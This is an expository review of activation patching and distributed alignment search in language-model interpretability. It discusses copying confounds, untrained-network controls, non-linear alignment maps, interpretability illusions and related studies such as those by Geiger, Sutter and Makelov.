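Many sweeps use prompts for which only the source answer counts as a success. They can't separate a concept from a copied answer the way these designs do, but the layer where the effect begins is still somewhat informative.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, had ten models read short accounts of events and name the writer's emotion from a list of 13. They replaced the activation at the last position with one from an account that called for a different emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the whole activation had no effect in the early layers and worked from about layer 10 to the end. They call the success in the final layers "naturally an expected behavior" and give more weight to the success rate having already levelled off in the middle of the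 network.

Patching only what attention or the feed-forward block adds at a layer gave more information than patching the whole activation. Such a patch leaves out the earlier layers' work, so it isn't guaranteed to succeed near the end of the network. These patches worked in the middle layers and failed near the end. In Llama 3.2 1B, the attention patches worked at layers 9 to 11, and the feed-forward patches worked slightly later. The failures near the end suggest that the last layers mostly pass on an answer that is already there.

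At layer 9, the last position began to attend to emotionally important words in the account, but the results don't show what information attention copied from them. It could have copied the words themselves, in which case the feed-forward blocks may have computed the emotion from them, or it could have copied something that earlier layers had already computed at those words.

The exact layer is also uncertain, because each patch covered a window of five layers. At the last token position, overwriting five whole vectors in a row has the same effect as overwriting only the highest, because no other position attends to that one. The true onset could therefore be up to four layers deeper than the plotted number, depending on whether that number refers to the bottom, middle or top of the window.

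Multiple-choice questions show how much the onset depends on what differs between the prompts. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct questions with four options. One dataset has questions as simple as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The source and base prompts contained the same question with the right option in a different place, so the correct letter changed, for example from A to B. Patching the last position switched the model's answer starting at layer 24. Later layers increased the probability of the chosen letter and, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues, appeared to carry the choice forward.

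When the source prompt labelled its options Q, Z, R and X instead, the new letter took over decisively only from layer 29. Reading the intermediate vectors with the logit lens similarly showed that, on prompts with these unusual letters, the model first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't among the labels, and switched to the right letters at layer 29. Patching between prompts with letters and prompts with numbers also had its effect at layer 29, although numbers are common labels.

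Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, a patch at layer 24 between two prompts labelled A to D transfers something like "the second option", which looks like a copied "B" only because both prompts use the same letters. Patching between prompts that differ in both the answer's position and the symbols would test this. If the source answer is Z, in second place, and the base answer is A, in first place, a patch at layer 24 should produce B, the second symbol in the base prompt.

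### Ambiguous words and the rise towards the last layer

An effect that keeps growing towards the end of the network is easy to mistake for evidence of a concept. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared sentences that use the same word in two senses, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They patched the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the source sentence.

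| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23% | 66% | 95% |

These figures are for words with unrelated meanings, patched in one direction. Patching in the other direction gave similar results. The design rules out copying of the patched word as the cause of the difference, because the same word is at that position in both sentences.

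However, the same feature makes the curve start at no effect. The researchers kept only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 40% without a patch, and the early-layer figures are within that range.

The setup also fixes the effect at the last layer. Scott and colleagues must have read the next-token prediction at the ambiguous word itself, because the effect rises to about 95%, and late patches would have had no effect on a prediction read at the end of the sentence. At the ambiguous word, a patch in the last layer reproduces the source's prediction exactly, and in some cases the patched predictions were identical to the source's.

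Output copying therefore explains all of the effect in the last layer and probably most of it in the layers just below. It may not explain the rise in the middle layers, which shows that the vector at "bank" already contains information from the preceding words that affects the prediction of the next word. That information could be the sense of "bank", a copy of "steep" or "local", or the word's grammatical role. The pairs include "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight", where different words follow "book" for reasons of grammar alone.

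The vectors for the two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move closer together, even as the predictions diverge. Scott and colleagues use the late patches to argue that the distinction survives in the late layers. It does, but the different predictions are enough to show this without patching, because the same final vector can't produce two different predictions. Patching the ambiguous word and reading the prediction a few words later would better test whether the model goes on to use the sense.

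### A nearly perfect score in the first block

Successful patching at an early layer can also be misleading. Suppose a researcher patches only the output of each feed-forward block, at all positions, for the Dallas and Oakland prompts, and patching the first block alone moves the output 99% of the way to the source answer. The first block is still unlikely to have computed which state Oakland is in.

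The score can't be explained by the first block handling basic features that hardly differ between the prompts. If replacing the block's output changed nothing, the patch would score 0 on this scale.

Input copying is a better explanation. The first feed-forward block takes the token's embedding plus whatever the first attention step added as input, so its output at "Oakland" can act as a second embedding of that word. If later layers rely on this second embedding more than on the original, replacing it is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt.

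The two explanations predict different results for an unrelated source prompt. If the score came from features common to all prompts, nearly any sentence should work as the source. If it came from the copied word, an unrelated sentence should work if it has "Oakland" in the right place and fail otherwise.

### Several routes to the same fact

The result of even a well-controlled sweep tends to be a single layer, the one where the patch works best or starts to work. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested whether recalling a fact depends on any such layer in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

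They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing at the name. They copied the vector at the name from one layer into all higher layers at the same position and checked whether the model still answered correctly. On average this worked from layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

Hochman and colleagues describe the attribute as fully available by that point. But as in Meng and colleagues' experiment, the vector might hold only a cleaner version of the name, which the model then uses to compute "German" at later positions.

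Next, they searched for the layers that matter before that point. They let the name's vector skip some layers and replaced the vectors in those layers with ones from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for that answer. The remaining paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. In Llama, 33% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen.

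When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a second path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. When they joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other, the model still gave the right answer for about a third of the prompts.

The last vector on a path was also often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all higher layers but replaced everything below it with vectors for the other person, the model failed on 45% of the facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen. In those cases, later positions must also have used information from the name at earlier layers. About 15% of all paths required later positions to read the correct name at layer 0, before the network had processed it. The researchers found this unexpected because the attribute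 should not exist at that depth. It makes sense if attention sometimes copies part of the name directly to later positions and the model retrieves the fact there.

These results make it hard to interpret a single peak layer as the place where the model computes a concept. A successful patch at layer 12 doesn't separate that layer's contribution from those of earlier layers on the path. Disabling layer 12 might have little effect if other layers can compensate, so a weak effect doesn't show that the layer was unused. Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether the models use the second paths in ordinary runs or only when an intervention blocks the first. The depth of the second paths also depended on the method. In Llama, the average end point was layer 13.9 when they filled the skipped layers with a vector for another person, and layer 17.7 when they used the name's own earlier vector.

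## Patching part of an activation to tell a relation from the words it relates

Patching a whole vector can't distinguish the relation in the equality task from a copy of both items. A researcher can instead replace only the part that seems to carry the relation, then check whether that part also carries the items.

Geiger and colleagues introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a causal model, a small explicit algorithm that the network might implement, with named intermediate variables. For the equality task, the variables could be "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches".

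### How the search works

1. Write down the causal model and choose one of its variables.
2. Multiply the activation by a rotation matrix R, which describes the same vector along new axes, and assign some of the new dimensions to the variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, replace only the assigned dimensions of the base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and let the remaining layers run.
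4. Make the same swap in the causal model, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's output matches the causal model's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Calculate the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The patched activation is

h(patched) = R⁻¹ [ P₀ R h(base) + P₁ R h(source) ]

where P₁ keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. A second variable adds another term, with its own dimensions and its own source.

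The rotation is necessary because a variable need not line up with individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, p and q, and answers True only if both are 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers True if they add up to more than 1.8. Take p = 0 and q = 1 as the base, and p = 1 and q = 1 as the source. If the first neuron stood for p, copying it from the source should change the answer to True. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, which adds up to only 1.54. Rotating the vector by 20 degrees turns the two dimensions back into p and q, and then the swap works.

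In this example, the method finds a variable that is one of the inputs. A causal model can therefore get a perfect IIA even if the network has only carried its input forward, so the score means little without the scores of other causal models for comparison.

### Equality in the first hidden layer

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on the equality task. It answered perfectly, even on items that were not in its training data. They ran the search with several causal models, including one that represents copying, in which the only intermediate variable is the identity of the first item and all comparison happens afterwards. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 dimensions per variable, where chance is 0.50.

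| Variables in the causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality relation only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The relations can be swapped separately in the first layer but hardly at all in later layers, probably because the second layer already starts to merge them into the answer. By the third layer, swapping the whole vector would reproduce the source's answer exactly, but no part of the vector works as a separate relation.

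Despite the low score for the first item, the part that carries the relation might still hold both items in some form. To test this, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside that part, looking for half of its dimensions that would act as the first item. In the version of the task that Sutter and colleagues describe, an item is a list of four numbers, so four of the part's eight dimensions would be just enough to hold one. The test scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

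In the same experiment, the IIA for both relations was still 0.97 with only two dimensions for each relation. This also counts against copying, because a pair of items takes eight dimensions, so two are probably too few to hold it.

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples used to train the rotation. Reusing those examples matters little, because a 16-dimensional rotation has only 120 free parameters and the researchers trained it on 640,000 examples.

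Geiger and colleagues conclude that the relations are "entirely abstracted from the entities participating in the relation". This is probably too strong for the first layer, which applies one linear map and sets negative values to zero. Its output therefore changes gradually with its input and can't be a clean yes or no for whether two lists of numbers match. The layer can hold something like the difference between the items, which is zero whenever they match. Swapping a difference would have the predicted effect, and nobody could recover the original items from it. The difference would still be a computed quantity, but it would vary among pairs that don't match.

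### Entailment that splits into two words

The second experiment used 12-layer BERT after training on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing instruments" entails "not playing sitars", but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. A natural causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation.

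BERT classifies text using the vector at a special token at the start of the input, and Geiger and colleagues patched that vector. With 256 dimensions per variable, the IIA was as follows.

| Variables in the causal model | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and lexical entailment | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Lexical entailment only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one of the words | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

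The first two rows are not enough to show that BERT has worked out the entailment by layer 9, because the copying model also scores 0.96 there. The splitting test gave a very different result from the one in the equality network. Inside the part that carried "entailment", a second rotation found the identity of a word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that this part is a "data structure" that holds the identities of the two words and does not encode the relation between them. The entailment model still scores 1.00 because later layers can work out the relation from the swapped words.

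The splitting test also has a weakness, because moving a word from the source pair into the base pair often predicts the same output as moving the relation. Suppose the source pair is "dog" and "animal", and the base pair starts with "cat". Moving the word "animal" predicts entailment, and so does moving the relation. The predictions differ if the source pair is "animal" and "dog" and the base pair starts with "poodle". Moving the word "dog" then predicts entailment, because a poodle is a dog, but moving the relation does not, because an animal need not be a dog. A high score supports word identities only to the extent that the test includes swaps where the two predictions differ.

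The scores again come from the training examples. This is a bigger concern than before because a rotation of 768 dimensions has about 295,000 free parameters, and the researchers trained the rotations for entailment and word identity on only 10,000 examples each. The search can also produce high scores in some untrained networks, or when it is allowed to use non-linear maps.

### Comparing the two depths

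The relation appeared in the first hidden layer of one network, and the stored words appeared three quarters of the way through the layers of the other. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater depth indicated greater abstraction.

But the two networks are too different to support a general rule about where relations form. The small network receives all four items in a single vector, so its first layer can compare them. In BERT, attention first has to move information about both words to the special token. Matching two lists of numbers is also much easier than determining that a taxi is a car. BERT must compare the words somewhere, since it answers correctly. It may do so after layer 9, and running the splitting test at layer 11 would help check this.

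A fairer comparison gives a transformer the equality task, as Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) did with images in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. Each image shows two pairs of coloured shapes. The shapes in a pair are either the same or different, and the model must classify whether both pairs have the same relation. Their main model was a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats small patches of the image as tokens. It was pretrained on images and captions with a method called CLIP, then trained on this task.

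A version of DAS could swap an object's shape or colour in the early layers, but from layer 5 on the swaps did no better than chance. The relation also became available at layer 5. Adding a single direction for "different" to the vectors of a matching pair made the model treat the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the direction for a pair's existing relation had little effect. So in this transformer, the objects' features came before the relation, which appeared a little less than halfway through the layers.

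A probe for the relation stayed accurate at the objects' positions in all the deeper layers, but adding the direction no longer worked there, so the model had apparently stopped using the relation at those positions. In those layers, the objects' positions attended almost entirely to background tokens, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that the processing had moved to those tokens.

The comparison was only partly abstract. On a simpler task with one pair, it still worked when the vectors for the objects' colours or shapes were replaced with sums of real ones, but not with random vectors. The order of the stages also depends on training. DINO, a model with the same kind of architecture but different earlier training, did not go through these stages on the task with two pairs.

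### When the separate inputs stop working

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, followed a calculation through all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and wrote a separate causal model for each possible stage of the calculation. The stages are no numbers added yet, two added, and all three added.

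Each separate number could be swapped up to layer 4, but at layer 11 only the full sum could. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted perfectly. X + Y fitted best, probably because the model has access to X, but not yet to Z, when it processes Y.

The full sum, however, had perfect IIA at every layer, including those where the language model had not added anything. The causal model for the full sum predicts only that the patched run gives the source's answer. In an early layer, 256 dimensions are enough to carry over all three numbers, which later layers then add. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this causal model the trivial model. The failure to patch the numbers separately is the informative result, because once X can no longer be swapped without disturbing the rest, the language model has probably started to combine it with something.

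### Copying as a rival in larger models

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended distributed alignment search (DAS) to also learn how many dimensions a variable needs. The method was tested on Alpaca, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using the task of deciding whether a price lies between two bounds. A causal model that checks the price against the lower bound reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90, and one that checks both bounds reached 0.86. A causal model that only passes on the two bounds and leaves the comparison for later reached 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

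The result of the check appeared around layer 10, at a token shortly after the price, and the model later copied it to the last position. When the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the same rotation still worked, except in the top few layers at the last position. There, the activation seems tied to the output word, as one would expect from output copying.

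Wu and colleagues did not include copying the price among their alternative hypotheses, but in some cases it predicts a different answer from transferring the result of a check. Suppose the source has a price of 4 dollars and bounds of 5 and 9, and the base has a price of 1 dollar and bounds of 2 and 7. Transferring the failed lower-bound check would leave the answer at "No", while transferring the price would change it to "Yes". If such cases are common, an IIA of 0.90 limits how much of the result copying could explain.

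A copying mechanism and a more abstract one can both score well in the same layer. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, gave models short texts about a technician who uses one pronoun and a customer who uses another, and asked them to choose the technician's pronoun in a later sentence. A model could choose by retrieving the pronoun bound to the technician, repeating the most recent pronoun, or following a stereotype about the job. In Gemma-2-9B, both binding and repetition reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 10.

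Trinley and colleagues note that two mechanisms can score equally well on mixed data because they often predict the same pronoun. They therefore kept the learned rotations fixed and tested them on texts designed to distinguish the mechanisms. In Gemma-2-9B, the repetition rotation scored 0.99 and the binding rotation 0.26 on texts that isolate repetition. On another set, they scored 0.00 and 0.44, respectively. The repetition mechanism thus has its own part of the vector. Binding and stereotype behaved so similarly across the models that the test could not separate them.

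Output copying also needs its own test. *Mixing Mechanisms* resolved the ambiguity in its first dataset by using a source answer, such as "cod", that did not occur in the base text. In Gemma-2-2B, patching the whole vector at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching it one layer higher did. The lower layer evidently held a pointer with nothing to refer to in the base text, while the next layer held the answer itself.

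### Checking what else the swap changes

Another way to detect a copied word is to look for side effects. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for this and applies it to Llama 2 7B. Suppose a researcher finds the part of the vector for "Paris" that seems to carry the continent, and replaces it with the same part for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that Parisians speak French. If it says they speak Japanese, the part probably carries the city or something else that determines the language.

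Huang and colleagues measure how often the target attribute changes to the source's value and how often the other attributes stay the same. They also trained a version of DAS to meet both requirements at once, and it separated the attributes better than the other methods they compared. On the Dallas prompt, the same test would replace the part of the activation that carries the state and check that the model's answers about the city's name or population stay the same. Passing would rule out a full copy of "Oakland", but it would not show which layer computed the state, because the input embedding might already hold the state in a separable form.

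The search can also fail. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, found DAS the best of the methods they compared for locating a causal model's variables, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports little success with it on addition. The study looked for the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column, in two versions of a model. The best location was at layer 7, just before the model worked on that column. On new problems, swapping the carry produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may still represent the carry. As Wu and colleagues note, DAS can miss a variable that a network stores in a highly non-linear way, and it can only find variables that a researcher has thought to include.

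## When the search method supplies the result: untrained networks and powerful maps

Distributed alignment search can miss a variable that a network uses, and it can also find one that the network doesn't have. The search adjusts an alignment map, the function that matches parts of an activation to variables, and this map may do some of the computation itself. If an activation still holds copies of both items in the equality task, a flexible enough map could compare them and produce an activation that leads to the right answer.

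An untrained network is the natural control because it has the same architecture and carries its input forward from layer to layer, but hasn't learned the task. If the search scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the score is not evidence that training led the network to compute the variable.

Geiger and colleagues included this control in their original study of the equality task. They froze networks with random weights, which answered correctly only half the time, and searched for a rotation that would raise the IIA. The search failed in small networks but began to succeed once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

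They read this as a check that the search can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That is fair for their main experiment, where the layers had 16 or 32 neurons. But the search did find something in the large networks, which were also untrained. Each neuron in a random layer still computes a random mixture of the inputs and sets negative values to zero. Among thousands of such mixtures, some combination is likely to track whether two items match, and a search can pick it out. Activations in current language models have thousands of dimensions, so the right control is an untrained model of the same size.

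### What an unrestricted map can do

The problem gets worse when the map doesn't have to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that for any causal model and any network that solve the same task, some invertible map gives a perfect IIA. They need five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation from which the remaining layers would give that answer.
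4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the causal model its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second assumption, injectivity, for transformers. The third can fail for models with a large vocabulary, which may be unable to output certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

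The proof uses the map as a kind of lookup table. Suppose a network has memorised "Dallas, Austin" and "Oakland, Sacramento" as word pairs and doesn't represent states. Each prompt has a distinct activation, so the map can write "Texas" into one coordinate for the Dallas prompt and "California" for the Oakland prompt, and keep everything else about the prompt in the other coordinates. Swapping that one coordinate combines "California" with the rest of the Dallas prompt, which no real prompt does. The map can therefore turn this combination back into any activation that isn't already assigned to another combination, including one from which the remaining layers output "Sacramento". With a map built this way, the swap works every time, even though the information about states is in the map and not in the network.

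Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Constructing the map requires perfect information about the network and its inputs, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

### The equality task with stronger maps

Sutter and colleagues went back to the equality task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They compared maps that pick out individual neurons, linear maps like those in the original study, and non-linear maps made from a small reversible neural network. This time, they measured IIA on new examples.

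With linear maps, the scores for the equality relations dropped substantially by the third layer, as in the original study, but with non-linear maps they were nearly perfect at every layer. Only the readout of the answer remains after the third layer, so a non-linear map that scores well there probably does most of the comparing itself.

A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the relations are present in the first layer and gone by the third, while one using non-linear maps would find them in every layer, and neither would have made a measurement error. "The variable is at this layer" is shorthand for the claim that some map of a given class picks out a part of this layer that behaves like the variable, so whether it is true can depend on the class. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in causal abstraction generally, exact agreement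 between two models under interventions doesn't establish where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one.

The non-linear maps also worked on networks with random weights, where the most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA in the first layer. The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they fail its fifth assumption. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. In untrained networks, later layers were also easier to align than earlier ones, so scores can rise with depth even without training.

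One result seems to contradict the theorem. For the causal model that only stores the first item, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps lacked the capacity to represent it. When they trained on only 1,000 examples, IIA exceeded 99% on the training data, but with 1.28 million examples it stayed at or below 55% even on the training data.

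The network hadn't discarded the item, since no two of 1.28 million inputs shared an activation. But inputs that agreed on both relations had become hard to tell apart. The smallest distance between two such inputs fell from 0.085 at the input to about 0.0003 in the third layer, while the smallest distance between inputs that differed in a relation fell from 0.16 to 0.015. Only a very fine-grained map can separate inputs that close together. This explanation is plausible, but a map that fits 1,000 examples may have memorised them, so the experiment doesn't show that later layers could use the first item.

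Powerful maps find some variables more easily than others, so they might still pick out the right causal model. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is True if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One causal model computes whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns True if either condition holds. The other computes whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the first and last pairs matches, then returns True if both conditions hold. They trained one network to store the first model's variables and another to store the second's.

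With linear maps, the correct causal model scored about 1.00 at the second layer in both networks, while the wrong model scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler maps, because training had placed the variables in particular neurons, where a simple map can find them.

### Names in an untrained language model

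The experiments on language models used Pythia, a family of models with public copies from every stage of training. The prompts had the form "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a capable model completes with "Juana". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

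With non-linear maps at the middle layer, models with random weights reached 100% IIA at all four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet Sutter and colleagues could still align them after training, though less well than before. An untrained model provides little here beyond a different activation for each prompt, so the map must have learned most of the task itself.

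The test sentences in this experiment were new, but they reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps still did reasonably well. The earlier success on random weights therefore seems to have depended on particular names, which the activations carried forward and the map had learned to handle. The untrained network was copying its input, and the map was doing the computation that the network appeared to do.

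Testing on unseen words is a valuable control, but not always sufficient. In the equality task, every test item is a fresh list of random numbers, and untrained networks still scored above 80%. This may be because a map can learn to compare lists of numbers in general, whereas an untrained model gives a new name an arbitrary vector unlike any the map was trained on.

### Limiting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability at the task, which began to appear around step 3,000, while the most complex non-linear maps had almost perfect IIA from the start. Linear maps therefore seem to be the better measure, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the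 feature linearly, but there is evidence that networks store some features non-linearly. Even a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

Researchers can also report how complex a map has to be before it succeeds, and compare this between trained and untrained networks. If a one-layer map is enough to find a variable after training, but finding it before training takes an eight-layer map, training has probably made the variable more accessible. It is hard to decide how much accuracy must improve to justify a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers disagreed about the same question for probes and never settled it. Researchers used random-label controls to catch probes that memorise, and these controls have already been adapted to patching, but they too only measure what the map could have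 learned by itself.

### A patch that works through a dormant direction

Linear maps have a weakness of their own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. They consider a patch along a single direction, a vector v of length 1. It replaces the base activation's component along v with the source's:

h(patched) = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v

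Patching along a direction v changes the output only if the two activations differ along v and movement along v affects the output. Two unrelated directions can each have one of these properties. The activations differ along a *disconnected* direction, but no later layer uses it. Movement along a *dormant* direction would affect the output, but the activations have the same value along it in both prompts. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to move the activation along the dormant one.

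Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. The runs below use a base input of 3 and a source input of 7.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
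| Source | (7, 0, 7) | 7 |
| Base, patched at the third unit | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| Base, patched along the sum of the first two | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |

The last two rows have the same output, so we can't tell from the patch which direction carries the signal in an ordinary run. In the last row, the second unit has the value 2, which no input produces.

A leftover copy of the input word is a good candidate for the disconnected direction. Suppose the activation retains "Oakland" in a direction that no later layer reads, and another direction can push the output towards "Sacramento". A search could combine the two directions and report the result as a direction for the state.

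Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Their search identified a direction inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. Feed-forward blocks are especially prone to the illusion because their hidden activations have many more dimensions than their output, so most directions have a large component that does not affect the output. The researchers consider the illusion less likely in the residual stream, where their search identified a direction for the same information that held up under further tests.

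They also propose checking for an illusion by splitting v into the part that the block's output matrix discards and the part that it passes on, then patching along the second part alone. In the example above, this means patching only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. A patch that still works as well as before is evidence against an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had applied alignment search to Alpaca, published a reply in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues argued that using directions which later layers ignore is not a fault in itself. There is no reason to expect a network to keep a real variable at right angles to everything that the next step discards, so a faithful direction can also have a discarded part. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions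 may be artefacts of how one evaluates the patch and depend on one's definition of causality.

The reply shows why finding a discarded part is not enough to dismiss a patch. It is a weaker objection to the proposed check, because a faithful direction should pass that check. If the variable moves the activation along the whole of v, the part that later layers read also differs between the prompts, and patching that part alone still changes the output.

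The two sides still disagree about what a successful patch should show. The combined direction in the toy network counts as a variable if a variable is whatever controls the output in the predicted way, but not if it has to be what the network uses in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the faithful and illusory directions. They argue that such a rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from different components, and they find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward block on the path between two communicating components contains a genuine copy of the variable.

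### Joining two unrelated concepts

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues extend the problem to directions that the model does use. They ask whether a search can connect any direction that separates the inputs with any direction that steers the output. To test this, they built a causal model in which the verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman", a rule that no competent model of English follows. Yet in Pythia-1b, they found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb.

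They used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two of the rotated dimensions. A made-up example shows why adding the linear map helps. Let the first coordinate be gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let the second be number, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. "Man" is then (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). After a pure rotation, a patch along one direction has to read and write along that same direction, so it can move the number from −1 to at most 0, the border between singular and plural. A general linear map can read gender along one direction and write along another, which moves "man" to (1, 1), well into the plural region.

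The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another steers the output, and the gaps are large enough compared with the spread within each group. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions, so restricting the search to rotations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

The carry in addition is a more realistic example than the rule about "man" and "woman". Earlier work with rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found it in layer 20. Swapping the carry from "18 and 11" into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the patched model's answers matched such predictions well.

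Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether the model needs these two dimensions by removing them and having it do ordinary sums. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. If the model had relied on these two dimensions for the carry, many more sums should have gone wrong. They may still play a minor role, and the researchers note that models can compensate for missing parts. As further evidence against such reliance, the researchers could also use the direction that distinguishes carrying from not carrying to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition requires.

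They also suggest checking such maps visually by moving activations to every point of the two-dimensional space and recording the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the carry and the absurd rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

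### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders don't start from a causal model, so they can't impose a particular algorithm, but experiments that use them still need the untrained control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

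To measure how interpretable the features were, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from texts that activate it. Llama then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored worse in the smallest.

In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that "Dallas" never had the same vector twice. Scores fell to near chance. The random models, in contrast, gave each token a consistent vector, even when that vector was random. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough to produce features that a language model can explain, even without learned weights in the layers above.

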